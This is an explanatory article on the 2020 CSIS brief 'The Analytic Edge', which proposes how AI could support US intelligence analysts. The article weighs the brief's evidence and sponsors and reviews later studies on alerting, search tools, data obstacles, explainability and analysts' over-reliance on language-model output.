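# "The Analytic Edge": the 2020 CSIS brief on artificial intelligence in intelligence analysis

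## What the brief is, who produced it and what it rests on

*The Analytic Edge* is a research brief about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in intelligence analysis. Brian Katz, a former military analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wrote it, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 9 October 2020. It concerns the US intelligence community (IC), which consists of the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and more than a dozen other government agencies.

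Katz argues that AI cannot replicate strategic analysis, in which analysts explain to senior policymakers why something is happening, where it is heading and what it means for them. But it can take over or support parts of the work that precedes such analysis, especially sorting, searching and summarizing incoming reports. Handing those tasks to software gives analysts what Katz calls "strategic bandwidth", meaning time and attention to think and write about larger questions. Much of the brief examines where software might help, and the rest covers the obstacles, including analysts' own habits, and what the agencies should do.

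### What an all-source analyst does

Katz wrote for people who already know how intelligence analysis works. An all-source analyst answers policymakers' questions using every kind of intelligence available, secret and public. Analysts group intelligence by its source. Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people, typically foreign agents recruited by case officers. Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) from imagery and location data. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from material anyone can read or buy, such as newspapers, social media and commercial satellite pictures. Reports of all these kinds, along with diplomatic cables, arrive in a queue that analysts call their "traffic".

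In CIA's *A Day in the Life of a Science, Technology, and Weapons Analyst*, a serving officer describes reading the overnight reporting most mornings and using it to decide what to do next. The officer spends some days entirely on the data about one event, and others turning finished analysis into a paper or a briefing.

*The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019), a chapter in a National Academies survey of what social science could offer the intelligence agencies, gives a fuller account. Each analyst has an "account", which may be as broad as China's Communist Party or as narrow as the daily habits of one terrorist leader. The analyst keeps a running list of questions about it, filters incoming reports for relevant items, reads those closely, judges what each is worth and files it. Analysts often filter by title or subject heading, so they can miss a report whose originator described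 it wrongly. Judging a report often means combining it with another. For example, news that someone travelled to a certain city yesterday may make last week's report of a leadership meeting there more credible. Filing can mean breaking a report into who, what, where and when for a shared database, though some analysts rely on memory.

Most of this work supports immediate decisions. The National Academies say strategic analysis often begins where directly relevant information runs out, and the analyst must rely on history, logic and perhaps theory. Their committee also reported concern among observers and within the agencies that nearly a generation of war had pushed strategic work aside in favour of short pieces on pressing problems. Katz's promise of more bandwidth addresses that concern.

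The final, or "finished", product is a written report, a visual presentation or an oral briefing. The CIA recruiting brochure *Directorate of Analysis (DA)* lists four questions it should answer: what is happening, why, what might happen next, and what it means for US interests. Its readers include Cabinet members, members of Congress, military officers and, through the President's Daily Brief, the President. Becky Root, who spent about 15 years at the CIA, describes writing for the Daily Brief in *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*. An item often runs to a single page, with the main point in its first sentence, and goes through many rounds of review. The President receives it as the judgment of the whole intelligence community rather than of its author.

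Analysts call the methods behind such a page "tradecraft", and much of it is set out in written rules. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, lists nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate reported information from their own assumptions, weigh alternative explanations and point out when a judgment has changed since the last product. The directive also defines terms for probability, so "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts may not state a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which describes how solid the basis for a judgment is. Anything a machine contributes to a finished product has to meet these rules.

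### The task force and the AIM initiative

The brief came out of the CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force, which CSIS launched on 5 March 2020 (CSIS, 2020). Its co-chairs were Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, formerly the second-ranking official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They were joined by twelve commissioners, nearly all of them former senior government officials. John McLaughlin had been acting director of the CIA, Robert Cardillo had led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Jason Matheny had run the intelligence community's advanced research agency. Amy Zegart of Stanford was one of the few academics.

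Katz, the research director, wrote the brief. According to his CSIS profile, he had spent a decade at the CIA as a military analyst and team chief, and had been country director for Syria in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. That experience shows in his complaints about hand-kept spreadsheets and "error-riddled .kmz files" (a format for map data), problems he would have known from his work as an analyst.

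The task force planned its year as three research phases of three months each, covering in turn the collection, analysis and distribution of intelligence. CSIS published Katz's framing paper, *The Intelligence Edge*, in April 2020. *The Collection Edge* reported the results of the first phase on 13 July, and *The Analytic Edge* reported those of the second in October. CSIS published no separate brief on distribution and included those findings in the final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, in January 2021. The final report made more than 100 recommendations based on the year's work.

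Haines left at the end of July 2020, more than two months before the analysis brief came out, so O'Sullivan was the only co-chair by then. By the following January, Haines was the designated director of national intelligence, according to the Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021), so someone who knew the task force's ideas was about to take charge of the agencies they concerned.

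Katz built on an existing ODNI plan for AI, Augmenting Intelligence using Machines (AIM), which was released on 16 January 2019, as C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019) reported. *The Analytic Edge* starts from a problem described in ODNI's *The AIM Initiative*, which is that data grow exponentially while the workforce that must interpret them does not. *The AIM Initiative* cites an estimate that, at the current pace of collection, the government would need more than eight million imagery analysts by 2037. This estimate, the best-known figure for the problem, came from a 2017 speech by Cardillo, who later sat on the task force.

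ODNI arranged its planned investments by how soon it expected results. Shared data and computing infrastructure came first, because everything else depended on it. In the short term, the agencies were to adopt "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, from commercial and open-source suppliers. In the medium term, ODNI planned to invest in making AI dependable and in systems that relate several kinds of data, such as text and images. Long-term investment was for basic research on "sense-making", a shared understanding between people and machines that went beyond answering a single narrow question. Katz adopted ODNI's diagnosis and largely kept the near-term emphasis, asking what analysts could do with tools that already existed or soon would.

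### What software could do with text in October 2020

Judging the proposals depends a good deal on which tools those were, and the task force's own papers show how it saw the field. In *The Collection Edge*, Katz describes natural language processing (NLP), the methods for handling text and speech, as moving from transcription, voice identification and translation towards "more sophisticated, human-like capabilities" such as summarizing narrative text and detecting emotion, so summarization was still an emerging capability in July 2020. ODNI had been even more cautious. Its 2019 strategy lists "discourse generation", roughly the production of connected text, as a subject for long-term basic research.

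That timetable was already becoming outdated. In mid-2020 OpenAI began giving selected outside users access to GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs and attempt an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt. Its output also included invented facts, and it could process only a few pages at a time. ChatGPT, which made such a system available to the general public, was released two years later.

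Katz mentions neither GPT-3 nor large language models in the body of the brief. He mostly describes separate tools for ranking traffic, recommending reports the way a shopping site recommends products, extracting names and places, and mapping links between people. Many of these tools would have to learn from examples labelled by hand by staff with security clearances. He does not describe a single general system that an analyst could instruct in plain English.

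In the April framing paper, Katz wrote that AI "can" gather the material for a daily update on world events and generate a written summary. In the October brief, he wrote more carefully that analysts "could" use AI this way, correcting the draft and adding context. Most of the brief's proposals are worded like this. They describe what seemed feasible to well-informed people in 2020, and Katz does not present them as reports of systems already in use at the agencies.

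### How the evidence was gathered, and who paid

An appendix to the final report explains the method, which was the same in all three phases. The CSIS team reviewed the literature and, over the year, held dozens of interviews and "deep-dive" briefings with officials, congressional staff, researchers and people from technology and defence firms. Once in each phase, the commissioners met outside experts and selected officials to hear and respond to the first findings.

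Nobody tested a tool for the brief, which contains no error rate for a summarizer, no comparison of analysts working with and without software, and no count of the hours analysts spend on sorting. The last gap matters most because the central claim is about time. For software to create strategic bandwidth, sorting and summarizing must take up a large part of the day, checking the software's work must take less time than the software saves, and analysts must spend the saved hours on deeper analysis. Katz offers no measurements for any of these conditions, and there is reason to doubt that the last would follow by itself. The National Academies found growing demand for short, quick products, and an office under that pressure might well spend its spare hours writing more of them.

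The thesis also predates the research. The April framing paper, published six weeks after the launch, already uses "strategic bandwidth" as the heading of its section on analysis. It also includes several of the proposals, such as smarter search, machine tests of an analyst's conclusions and the handing over of routine summaries. One example question about an adversary's strategy appears in both papers in almost the same words. Framing papers are supposed to state hypotheses, but interviews about "opportunities and limitations" were unlikely to overturn the premise that the agencies should adopt the technology. The final report itself warns that agencies in a rush may skip the first question, which is why they should use AI at all. The phase-two research does seem to have changed Katz's view of the obstacles. In April he focused on procurement, data silos and unexplained outputs, but by October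 he thought the greatest barrier might be the analysts.

Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and Thomson Reuters Special Services (TRSS) sponsored the task force. At least one has a direct stake in the conclusion, since Booz Allen promotes AI-powered "sensemaking" for all-source analysts on its website. More than a dozen technology firms also briefed the task force during the year, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Primer AI. The final report does not break the list down by phase, so readers cannot tell which of them spoke about analysis. Katz also does not separate, in the body of the brief, what working analysts told the team from what vendors told it, so a claim that a tool "could" find patterns no human reader would notice might have come from either.

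The brief discloses its sponsors at the end, and the final report thanks the firms that gave briefings. ODNI also advised the team throughout the year, and senior staff of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency contributed, as did the professional staff of both congressional intelligence committees. Katz describes analysts as overwhelmed by the "AI solutions" on offer and unimpressed with their usefulness for strategic work, which a sponsor selling such products is unlikely to have asked for.

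The brief is most useful as an informed account of what intelligence analysis was like from the inside in 2020 and what irritated the people doing it. It is much less useful for judging how well any software would perform. CSIS takes no policy positions and attributes the views in the brief solely to its author, Katz, so the former agency chiefs on the task force contributed their experience but did not formally endorse Katz's conclusions.

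## How the brief divides analytic work between analyst and machine

In the CSIS brief, Katz divides the work by the questions a finished product has to answer. Software is most useful for establishing what is happening, and it can also help measure the effects. It is worse at explaining why, because that takes knowledge of foreign leaders' motives, history and personalities. Katz thinks machines may improve at this and so become more useful for judging where events are heading. Katz leaves it to human analysts to explain what events mean for US policy.

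One of Katz's examples of a high-level question is whether mass protests in "country X" will descend into civil war. To answer it, an analyst needs to know how many people are on the streets, which army units have moved, what the protesters want and whether soldiers would obey an order to shoot. Software can help count crowds and track units, but the loyalty of soldiers is much harder to infer from data. Katz does not apply the proposed workflow to this question, so the details about country X below are invented.

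### Sorting the incoming reports

The workflow begins with the analyst's queue of cables, intercepts, sensor data and social media posts. The analyst tells the software which topics matter and what would count as critical or unusual. For country X, the analyst might ask for anything about troop movements, defections or looted weapons. The software moves matching reports to the top and flags the urgent ones. The analyst still reads the top of the list, judges what each report is worth and decides whether to warn policymakers. An important report that matches none of the chosen topics, such as a dull cable about unpaid army wages, could easily end up at the bottom.

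Katz also wants the ranking to adapt to each analyst. The software would record an analyst's searches and reading habits and use them to recommend further reports, so someone who opened an intercept about a general might get a related report from a human source. With "collaborative filtering", it would also draw on the habits of similar readers in other teams and agencies. The country X analyst could then receive a report on dock strikes that a colleague elsewhere had found useful. The analyst would decide whether each recommendation was any good. Because the software learns from what people choose to read, their poor choices may lead to poor recommendations.

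Summarizing software groups long reports by topic and condenses them, so the analyst can scan the results and open only what looks important. Forty police reports from country X might become one paragraph about police breaking up protests in six cities. That paragraph might leave out the most important fact, that one unit refused to fire, or a warning that the source heard the story second-hand. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, so they have to go back to the original for anything they intend to use, and summaries save them time mainly on reports they can safely ignore.

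Software can also tag each report with times, places, people and events, so an analyst can find everything about one barracks, whatever the source. Analysts need to check the tags on important reports, because later steps rely on them and the software may assign a clash to the wrong one of two towns with the same name. In its final report, CSIS urged the agencies to move quickly to buy commercial tools for ranking, summarizing and categorizing, while watching for security risks and poor performance.

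### A worked example of alerting

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the team covering country X receives 10,000 reports a day, 10 of them important. An alerting tool catches 90 percent of the important reports and wrongly flags 1 percent of the unimportant ones.

- True alerts: 90 percent of 10, or 9.
- False alerts: 1 percent of 9,990, or about 100.
- Share of alerts that are right: 9 out of 109, or about one in twelve.

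The tool classifies about 99 percent of reports correctly, but most of its alerts are false because unimportant reports outnumber important ones by 999 to 1.

Analysts already filter the 10,000 reports by title or subject heading instead of reading them all, so the tool has to improve on that filtering. If checking each of its 109 alerts takes two minutes, the team spends more than three and a half hours a day on alerts, and only 18 minutes of that on real ones. A team that used to spend two hours skimming titles would lose time, although it might catch more. The tool also misses one important report among the 9,891 it did not flag, and analysts who worry about that report will keep skimming titles as well.

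Even if the tool caught every important report, only one alert in eleven would be right. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1 percent would help far more. The team would get about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them right, and could check them in under 40 minutes. For rarer events, a larger share of alerts would be false. If only one report in 10,000 pointed to a coming coup, the original tool would produce over a hundred false alerts for each true one.

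A language model might help people weed out the false alerts. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes a study in which 34 people looked for phishing emails and 24 looked for network intrusions. With a model's help, people raised fewer false alarms in the phishing task and missed fewer attacks in the intrusion task. The kind of error a model reduces seems to depend on the task, so an agency would have to measure both kinds on its own reports.

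### Search and self-updating knowledge bases

Once the queue is in order, the analyst searches for what it lacks. Katz wants software that can piece together things no report states, such as an adversary's strategy. The analyst and a data scientist choose words and tags that point to the subject and decide the order of the queries. The software searches many datasets, extracts names, places and events, and summarizes the results. Few reports from country X will mention a civil war directly, so the analyst might search for officers sending their families abroad, governors ignoring orders or villages forming militias. The search is only as good as the analyst's idea of how civil wars start. An analyst who expects the army to split may never search for militias, even with faster software.

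The results go into a knowledge base, a database that software fills and updates from new reports, using the analyst's categories. It would replace the analyst's hand-kept spreadsheets. For country X, it might hold an entry on each general, with the general's current post, relatives and last known location. The analyst designs the categories and corrects the entries. A rumour that appears in five reports can look like five confirmations, so each entry needs a link to its original source. Because entries update automatically, an analyst who wrote on Monday that a general commanded the capital's garrison also needs to know if that entry changed on Wednesday, and why.

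### Patterns, networks and anomalies

Software can use the pooled data to draw a network of people, organizations, places and events. Katz hopes it will find links that no reader could find by hand and suggest who has the most influence. It would also learn what normal activity looks like and set off a "tripwire" when something departs from it. The analyst would see all this on a map or chart that updates in near real time. NSA's *Strategic Partnerships and AI-Based Technologies to Improve Trust in Multimedia* (2025) also mentions research on AI systems for finding rare items in large amounts of data and discovering patterns of activity.

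In country X, the software might detect that a barracks that usually sends out 20 trucks a week has sent out 60. The analyst has to find out whether the army is preparing a crackdown, holding an exercise or delivering flood relief. Analysts must interpret network maps with the same care, because the person with the most links may be a general's driver, and the map will show the most detail about the people the agencies already watch.

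Mass protests also make it hard to define normal activity. When shops close, crowds block roads and soldiers move every day, a system trained on quiet months will flag almost everything as unusual. If it keeps updating its baseline to avoid this, it may treat a slow military build-up as normal. Katz especially wants software to catch small changes that add up to a strategic surprise, so analysts would need to keep comparing the present with a fixed earlier period.

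### Routine updates and crisis monitoring

Katz admits that some daily "intelligence" products merely summarize news and other public sources, because classified reporting arrives too late. Software could draft these summaries from the same material, and the analyst could correct them. For country X, the draft might be a morning page on crowds, arrests and road closures. This is the brief's most convincing candidate for automation, since the analyst adds little to the first draft. The draft can still mislead if ten news sites have copied one mistaken story.

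*SmartBook* (2023) describes a system of this kind, which writes situation reports from news and arranges them under strategic questions. Its developers studied it with 10 military personnel who had one to ten years of experience writing intelligence reports. Ten people are enough to tell a designer whether a draft is useful, but too few to show how much time an agency would save. The system also draws on news articles, which do not raise the problems that secret sources do.

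The machine would have to do more in crisis monitoring. Software would translate posts and articles, estimate the public mood, work out locations and warn of coming unrest. Analysts would use the warnings to decide where to direct classified collection. In country X, the system might show anger rising in a port city. But the people who post online may not be the people who would fight, and a city can look calm because the government has cut off the internet. In April 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, reported that it had found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, though it expected rapid change (SCSP 2025). On that evidence, these tools were better suited to helping analysts decide where to look than to answering the civil war question.

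### Testing the conclusion, and a conflict in the design

By this stage the analyst has a view, perhaps that the protests will fade because the army is loyal. Katz proposes that software search for reports that contradict it, check how accurate earlier judgments were and suggest other explanations. The analyst then answers the objections or changes the assessment. In its final report, CSIS says intelligence leaders could require analysts to respond to contrary machine analysis before a product goes to review. Analysts might treat this as a formality if the software raises many weak objections.

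The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, later set out to build such a tool. IARPA (2022) compared its REASON program to an automatic grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. The software would work on a draft report, point to evidence the analyst had not considered and help determine which explanation had the most support. In *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), IARPA planned nearly four years of development, with an independent team to test the systems, and said success was not guaranteed.

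IARPA's example of the problem was "Curveball", the source who invented most of the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and nobody told policymakers about the evidence of fabrication. A search tool can show an analyst a neglected report, but it cannot make the analyst believe it or make an agency pass on bad news.

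The personalized queue works against a tool that searches for contrary evidence. Suppose the country X analyst mostly opens reports that confirm the army's loyalty. The recommender learns from those choices and ranks similar reports higher. The analyst then opens more of them, which reinforces the ranking, while reports of discontent among the troops move down the list. Collaborative filtering can recommend the same reports to colleagues, who may then agree with the analyst partly because they have read the same things. If the contrary-evidence tool searches only the reports ranked highly in the queue, it will find little, and the analyst may take that as support for the original view.

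Katz proposed both tools in October 2020 without discussing the conflict, but the final report partly resolves it. The CSIS brief based recommendations on an analyst's portfolio and search history. The final report replaces search history with policymakers' immediate needs. It also proposes tuning systems for "the opposite" of an analyst's preferences, so that they find disconfirming reports and reports from outside the analyst's usual sources. This proposal appears in the chapter on distribution, as a way to strengthen what analysts present to policymakers, and analysts may already be committed to a view by that stage.

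A safer design would let the contrary-evidence tool search every report the analyst has permission to see, and ignore the analyst's reading history. This would take more of the analyst's time, since each serious objection needs an answer. The analyst would use some of the hours saved on sorting for checking, which is arguably better than using them to write more short updates.

### Experiments with analysts' tools

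Researchers have tested parts of this workflow, but their results are hard to combine. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews 74 studies and describes them as too varied to pool statistically. The closest test of Katz's idea is a German experiment in which Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues gave soldiers a demonstration tool called deepCOM. They reported the experiment in a preprint, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (December 2024), and published it in a journal under the same title in May 2025.

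DeepCOM used a large language model to answer questions from a set of documents, showing the passages it relied on, and to summarize each paragraph in a sentence. Separate software marked people, places, organizations and times (named entity recognition). Thirty soldiers took part, and the researchers excluded one for technical reasons. Of the rest, 14 used the AI functions and 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search and no summaries.

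The soldiers all had 30 minutes and the same 50 news articles about the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria in April 2017. All the articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. The soldiers answered a commander's questions, citing a source for each answer, and then rated how likely various claims were. The researchers compared the soldiers' answers with those of seven experienced military analysts, who had no AI and no time limit.

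The soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points, against 11.5 for the others, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Their probability ratings were also somewhat closer to the experts'. The gains were clearest on short factual questions, such as who controlled the area. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference on questions that needed a longer argument. The AI group scored a little higher on these too, and a study of 29 people could easily miss a modest benefit. This pattern fits Katz's view that software helps more with establishing what is happening than with explaining why it is happening.

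The AI search tool did badly when the right answer was "none". Two trick questions asked which other nations had joined the US air strike that followed the attack, and what signs pointed to a conventional explosion without poison gas. The tool got both wrong because it always found a passage that might fit. This is a serious fault for an analyst in a crisis, because if a policymaker asks which army units in country X have defected, "none so far" may be the most important thing to report.

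The experiment is weaker evidence that AI saves time. Nitzl and colleagues gave all the soldiers, who were aged 20 to 33, the same 30-minute deadline, so the results show better answers within that time, not fewer hours of work. The preprint infers a "massive time saving" from the experts' average of 3 hours and 49 minutes, but the experts had no deadline, and the soldiers without AI also finished in 30 minutes. One of the four authors worked for Aleph Alpha, the company that developed the tool. The test also used news articles, which are written in finished prose and are much easier to work with than classified traffic. An intercept may be a fragment of conversation, and the value of an agent's report depends on who the agent is and how the agent knows.

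Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured speed in two online experiments comparing search based on a language model with ordinary search. People using the model finished faster, and their decisions were about as accurate when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Colour-coded highlighting helped them notice errors without affecting the other results. Time savings on this kind of task are therefore real, but an agency would need to weigh them against the harm from mistakes, which could be much greater in a warning about civil war than in an online experiment.

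In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim than Katz did. They think AI models that handle several kinds of data are on track to automate strategic analysis itself, by combining satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents in a system that anyone with access could query. They support this with an "uplift study". The name suggests an improvement before one has been measured, but the term usually means a test of how access to AI changes what people can do (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026).

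Kruus and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it is too early to treat it as evidence against Katz's division of labour. Much of the data they describe is public or for sale, so good results would mostly support the brief's claims about open sources. Such results would not show whether a model can weigh a secret report from a source with a motive to lie.

It is still unclear how reliably current language models can answer questions about geopolitical and strategic reports, even public ones. That uncertainty led developers to build *GeopoliticalQA*, a benchmark released in October 2026 that contains 5,525 questions and answers based on 415 such reports. The benchmark can measure whether a model finds the right answer in a report. Finding out whether analysts do better work with the model, and how they use any time they save, would take an experiment inside an agency, with cleared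 staff and real intelligence traffic.

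## The obstacles: data, trust in machine output, and the habits of analysts

In the CSIS brief, Katz sorts the obstacles to AI into data, the limits of the algorithms, and the analysts themselves. Analysts may be unable to give a tool the right material, unable to defend what it produces, or unwilling to use it. Nearly all of these obstacles would lead analysts to use AI too little, and Katz writes very little about the chance that they would trust it too much.

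### Getting the data to the software

Katz hoped that sorting software would help with the volume of reports, but he doubted that it would be enough. New sensors and internet-connected devices might produce material faster than analysts could absorb it, even after sorting. By 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication.

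The agencies also keep secret material on classified networks (the "high side") and public material on ordinary ones (the "low side"). In the invented case of country X, the intercepted orders to an army unit would be on one network and the videos of its soldiers on another. Software that can reach only one network cannot detect that the orders and videos conflict. Engineers who train a model on public text may also struggle to move it to the high side and fit it into analysts' work there.

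Labelling the data was another obstacle. A typical tool of 2020 learned to recognize, say, a report of a defection from many examples that people had labelled by hand. An agency could not pay strangers on the internet to do this, as a company can, because it could not show them secret cables. Analysts and contractors with security clearances had to do it, which took time from the people the software was supposed to relieve. Katz thought hand labelling might work for a while but would become untenable as the data grew.

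Large language models have eased this problem more than the others. An analyst can describe a defection in a sentence and ask the model to find reports of one, with few examples or none. The agency still needs labels to test the model, so someone with a clearance has to read a sample of real reports and mark the right answers. That can take a lot of reading when important reports are rare. If one report in a thousand matters, as in the earlier alerting example, a random sample of 5,000 contains about five that matter.

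Language models do not by themselves connect separate networks. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, would not tell reporters whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Two years later, the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave agencies 120 days to start exchanging data and models across separately secured networks.

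Classification rules create a difficulty that Katz does not discuss. ODNI's AI directive for the intelligence community, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires each agency to decide whether a model could reveal or recreate classified material it has been exposed to. If it could, staff must by default give its output the highest classification of any of that material. If an agency trained such a model on top secret agent reports and then used it to summarize a newspaper article, the summary would be top secret too, unless other guidance allowed a lower marking. Mixing classified and public data, which Katz wanted, could therefore make the results harder to share. An agency could probably avoid this by using an unmodified commercial model that retains none of its input, but that model would learn nothing from the classified reports.

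In its final report, CSIS proposed two remedies that bear on data. Recommendation 9, to buy commercial tools for sorting and summarizing, has aged well because commercial developers later trained language models on public text, which spared the agencies much of the labelling. Recommendation 11 was to give analysts better access to open sources on unclassified systems, connected to their classified workspaces. This is harder because the agencies also have to organize their own data. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe described a "data sprint" to standardize data across the agency and make it easier to find and combine (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). The CIA evidently still had much of this work to do more than five years after the brief.

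### Why an unexplained finding is hard to use

Katz argued that AI can help only with tasks that people can define digitally, and that strategic analysis is hard to define that way. Analysts combine written standards with rules of thumb, cultural knowledge and intuition, and few of them could write down how they do it. This was a good argument against the tools of 2020, but it is weaker against language models, which learn to write arguments from existing text without anyone spelling out the steps. At the US Army War College, Boyce et al. (2026) had panels of military and civilian faculty examine ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 on a capstone assessment, and no examiner failed any of them. This shows that a model can make a strategic argument that satisfies expert examiners, but passing a course does not require judging whether a secret agent is lying, as intelligence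 work can.

Katz's objection about explainability is stronger. ODNI's standards require analysts to show their evidence and reasoning, but nobody can say exactly why many of the most capable systems produce a given output. An analyst who relies on that output cannot show what evidence supports it, when it stops being valid or how much confidence it deserves. Katz concludes that such findings are "untrustworthy and unusable".

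Output that nobody can explain is unusable as evidence, but it can still be useful in other ways. If the software moves a cable about unpaid army wages to the top of the country X queue and nobody knows why, the analyst can still read the cable, judge it and cite it, and the reason for the ranking no longer matters. The reason does matter if the software rates a colonel as a likely coup plotter and points to no report. An agency might accept such ratings from a system with a good record, much as it accepts readings from a sensor, but a system that was reliable in quiet years may not be reliable in a crisis. CSIS acknowledges this in the final report, which describes AI as "brittle" because it can fail in strange ways when conditions change slightly.

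Language models can at least write out their evidence and reasoning, so reviewers can check how well they meet the official standards. With ODNI's support, John Borek and Seth Marcotte used its scale for rating tradecraft to evaluate output from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and compared the results with those of human analysts. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes the work. The models struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, to express uncertainty, and to distinguish between facts, assumptions and judgments. They received their highest ratings for considering alternatives, explaining relevance and implications, and arguing clearly.

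This result supports Katz on explainability, because the models did badly on the standards that let a reader check everything else. It fits less well with his view that explaining implications is the human analyst's unique strength. However, the scale measures how well a product shows its reasoning, so a well-argued mistake can score highly. The university does not say how much better or worse the models did than the people, so the study is more useful for deciding what a reviewer should check first than for deciding whether to use a model at all.

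Some of the analysts' distrust is justified, because even a system that explains itself perfectly can start from flawed inputs. Analysts can introduce bias when they frame a question, choose the data or word a request to a language model. Adversaries can plant fake images and documents or tamper with the data that a system learns from. Katz adds that adversaries may not need to succeed, since convincing analysts that their AI is compromised could be enough to stop them using it. The intelligence scholar Robert Dover thinks the field has no mature way to avoid manipulation and that even sophisticated systems remain highly vulnerable.

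Katz proposed placing data scientists in analytic units, where they could learn the subject and analysts could learn how the models work. He also wanted analysts to tell policymakers how they had used AI, how much weight they gave it and how it affected their confidence. Recommendation 15 in the final report would add a module on this at the CIA's Sherman Kent School, which trains analysts. Policymakers need that information, but even trained analysts cannot supply it if their tools keep no record of what they did.

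The article in The Cipher Brief proposes such a record. It calls for the tradecraft standards to cover the data that went into a system, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. Nobody seems to have settled how to check the result. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing asks how to verify that a model's output is objective and traceable to its sources.

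### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It was easier to overlook in 2020, when the lack of an explanation from a tool might have made a careful analyst wary. A language model will produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, and those reasons may not describe how it reached that answer.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people decide when to overrule it. In their online experiment, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people played hiring managers and predicted the hiring decision on each candidate. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers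 told them the model did not have it. For each candidate, they made a prediction alone, saw the model's recommendation and then predicted again. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

Among people who had the extra rating but saw none of the model's reasoning, final decisions agreed with the model 77.3 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 81.3 percent with brief reasoning and 81.7 percent with extensive reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. People who knew the model lacked an important fact still gave its advice more weight after reading its reasons.

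Analysts are often in this position because they know things about a source that the software does not. The loss of two or three points is modest, and people in every group made good use of what they alone knew. They were also judging invented candidates, for 7.5 cents per correct decision. Chen and colleagues point out that experts might resist better because they trust their own knowledge, or might do worse if the model uses their field's jargon.

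Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared different kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They divided 125 high school graduates into groups of 25, gave them hard science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, and asked whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
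|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their data, however, the full reasoning helped people accept right answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Arguments for and against did best at stopping people from accepting wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2 and 46.9 percent is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. Presenting arguments for and against still deserves a larger test with analysts, partly because it resembles Katz's proposal that software should look for evidence against an analyst's view.

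Neither experiment could detect a slow decline in skill. Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay for the CIA's journal, that platforms which reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that this rarely leads to an immediate error. If so, an agency could watch its error rate for a year and see nothing wrong. Dover also worries about analysts losing skills while their job shifts towards finding the machine's mistakes. A junior analyst who has never built an assessment from raw reports may not know what a bad one looks like, and a model that writes the first draft takes away some of the practice. These arguments rest on experience and theory, and nobody has yet measured the effect inside an agency.

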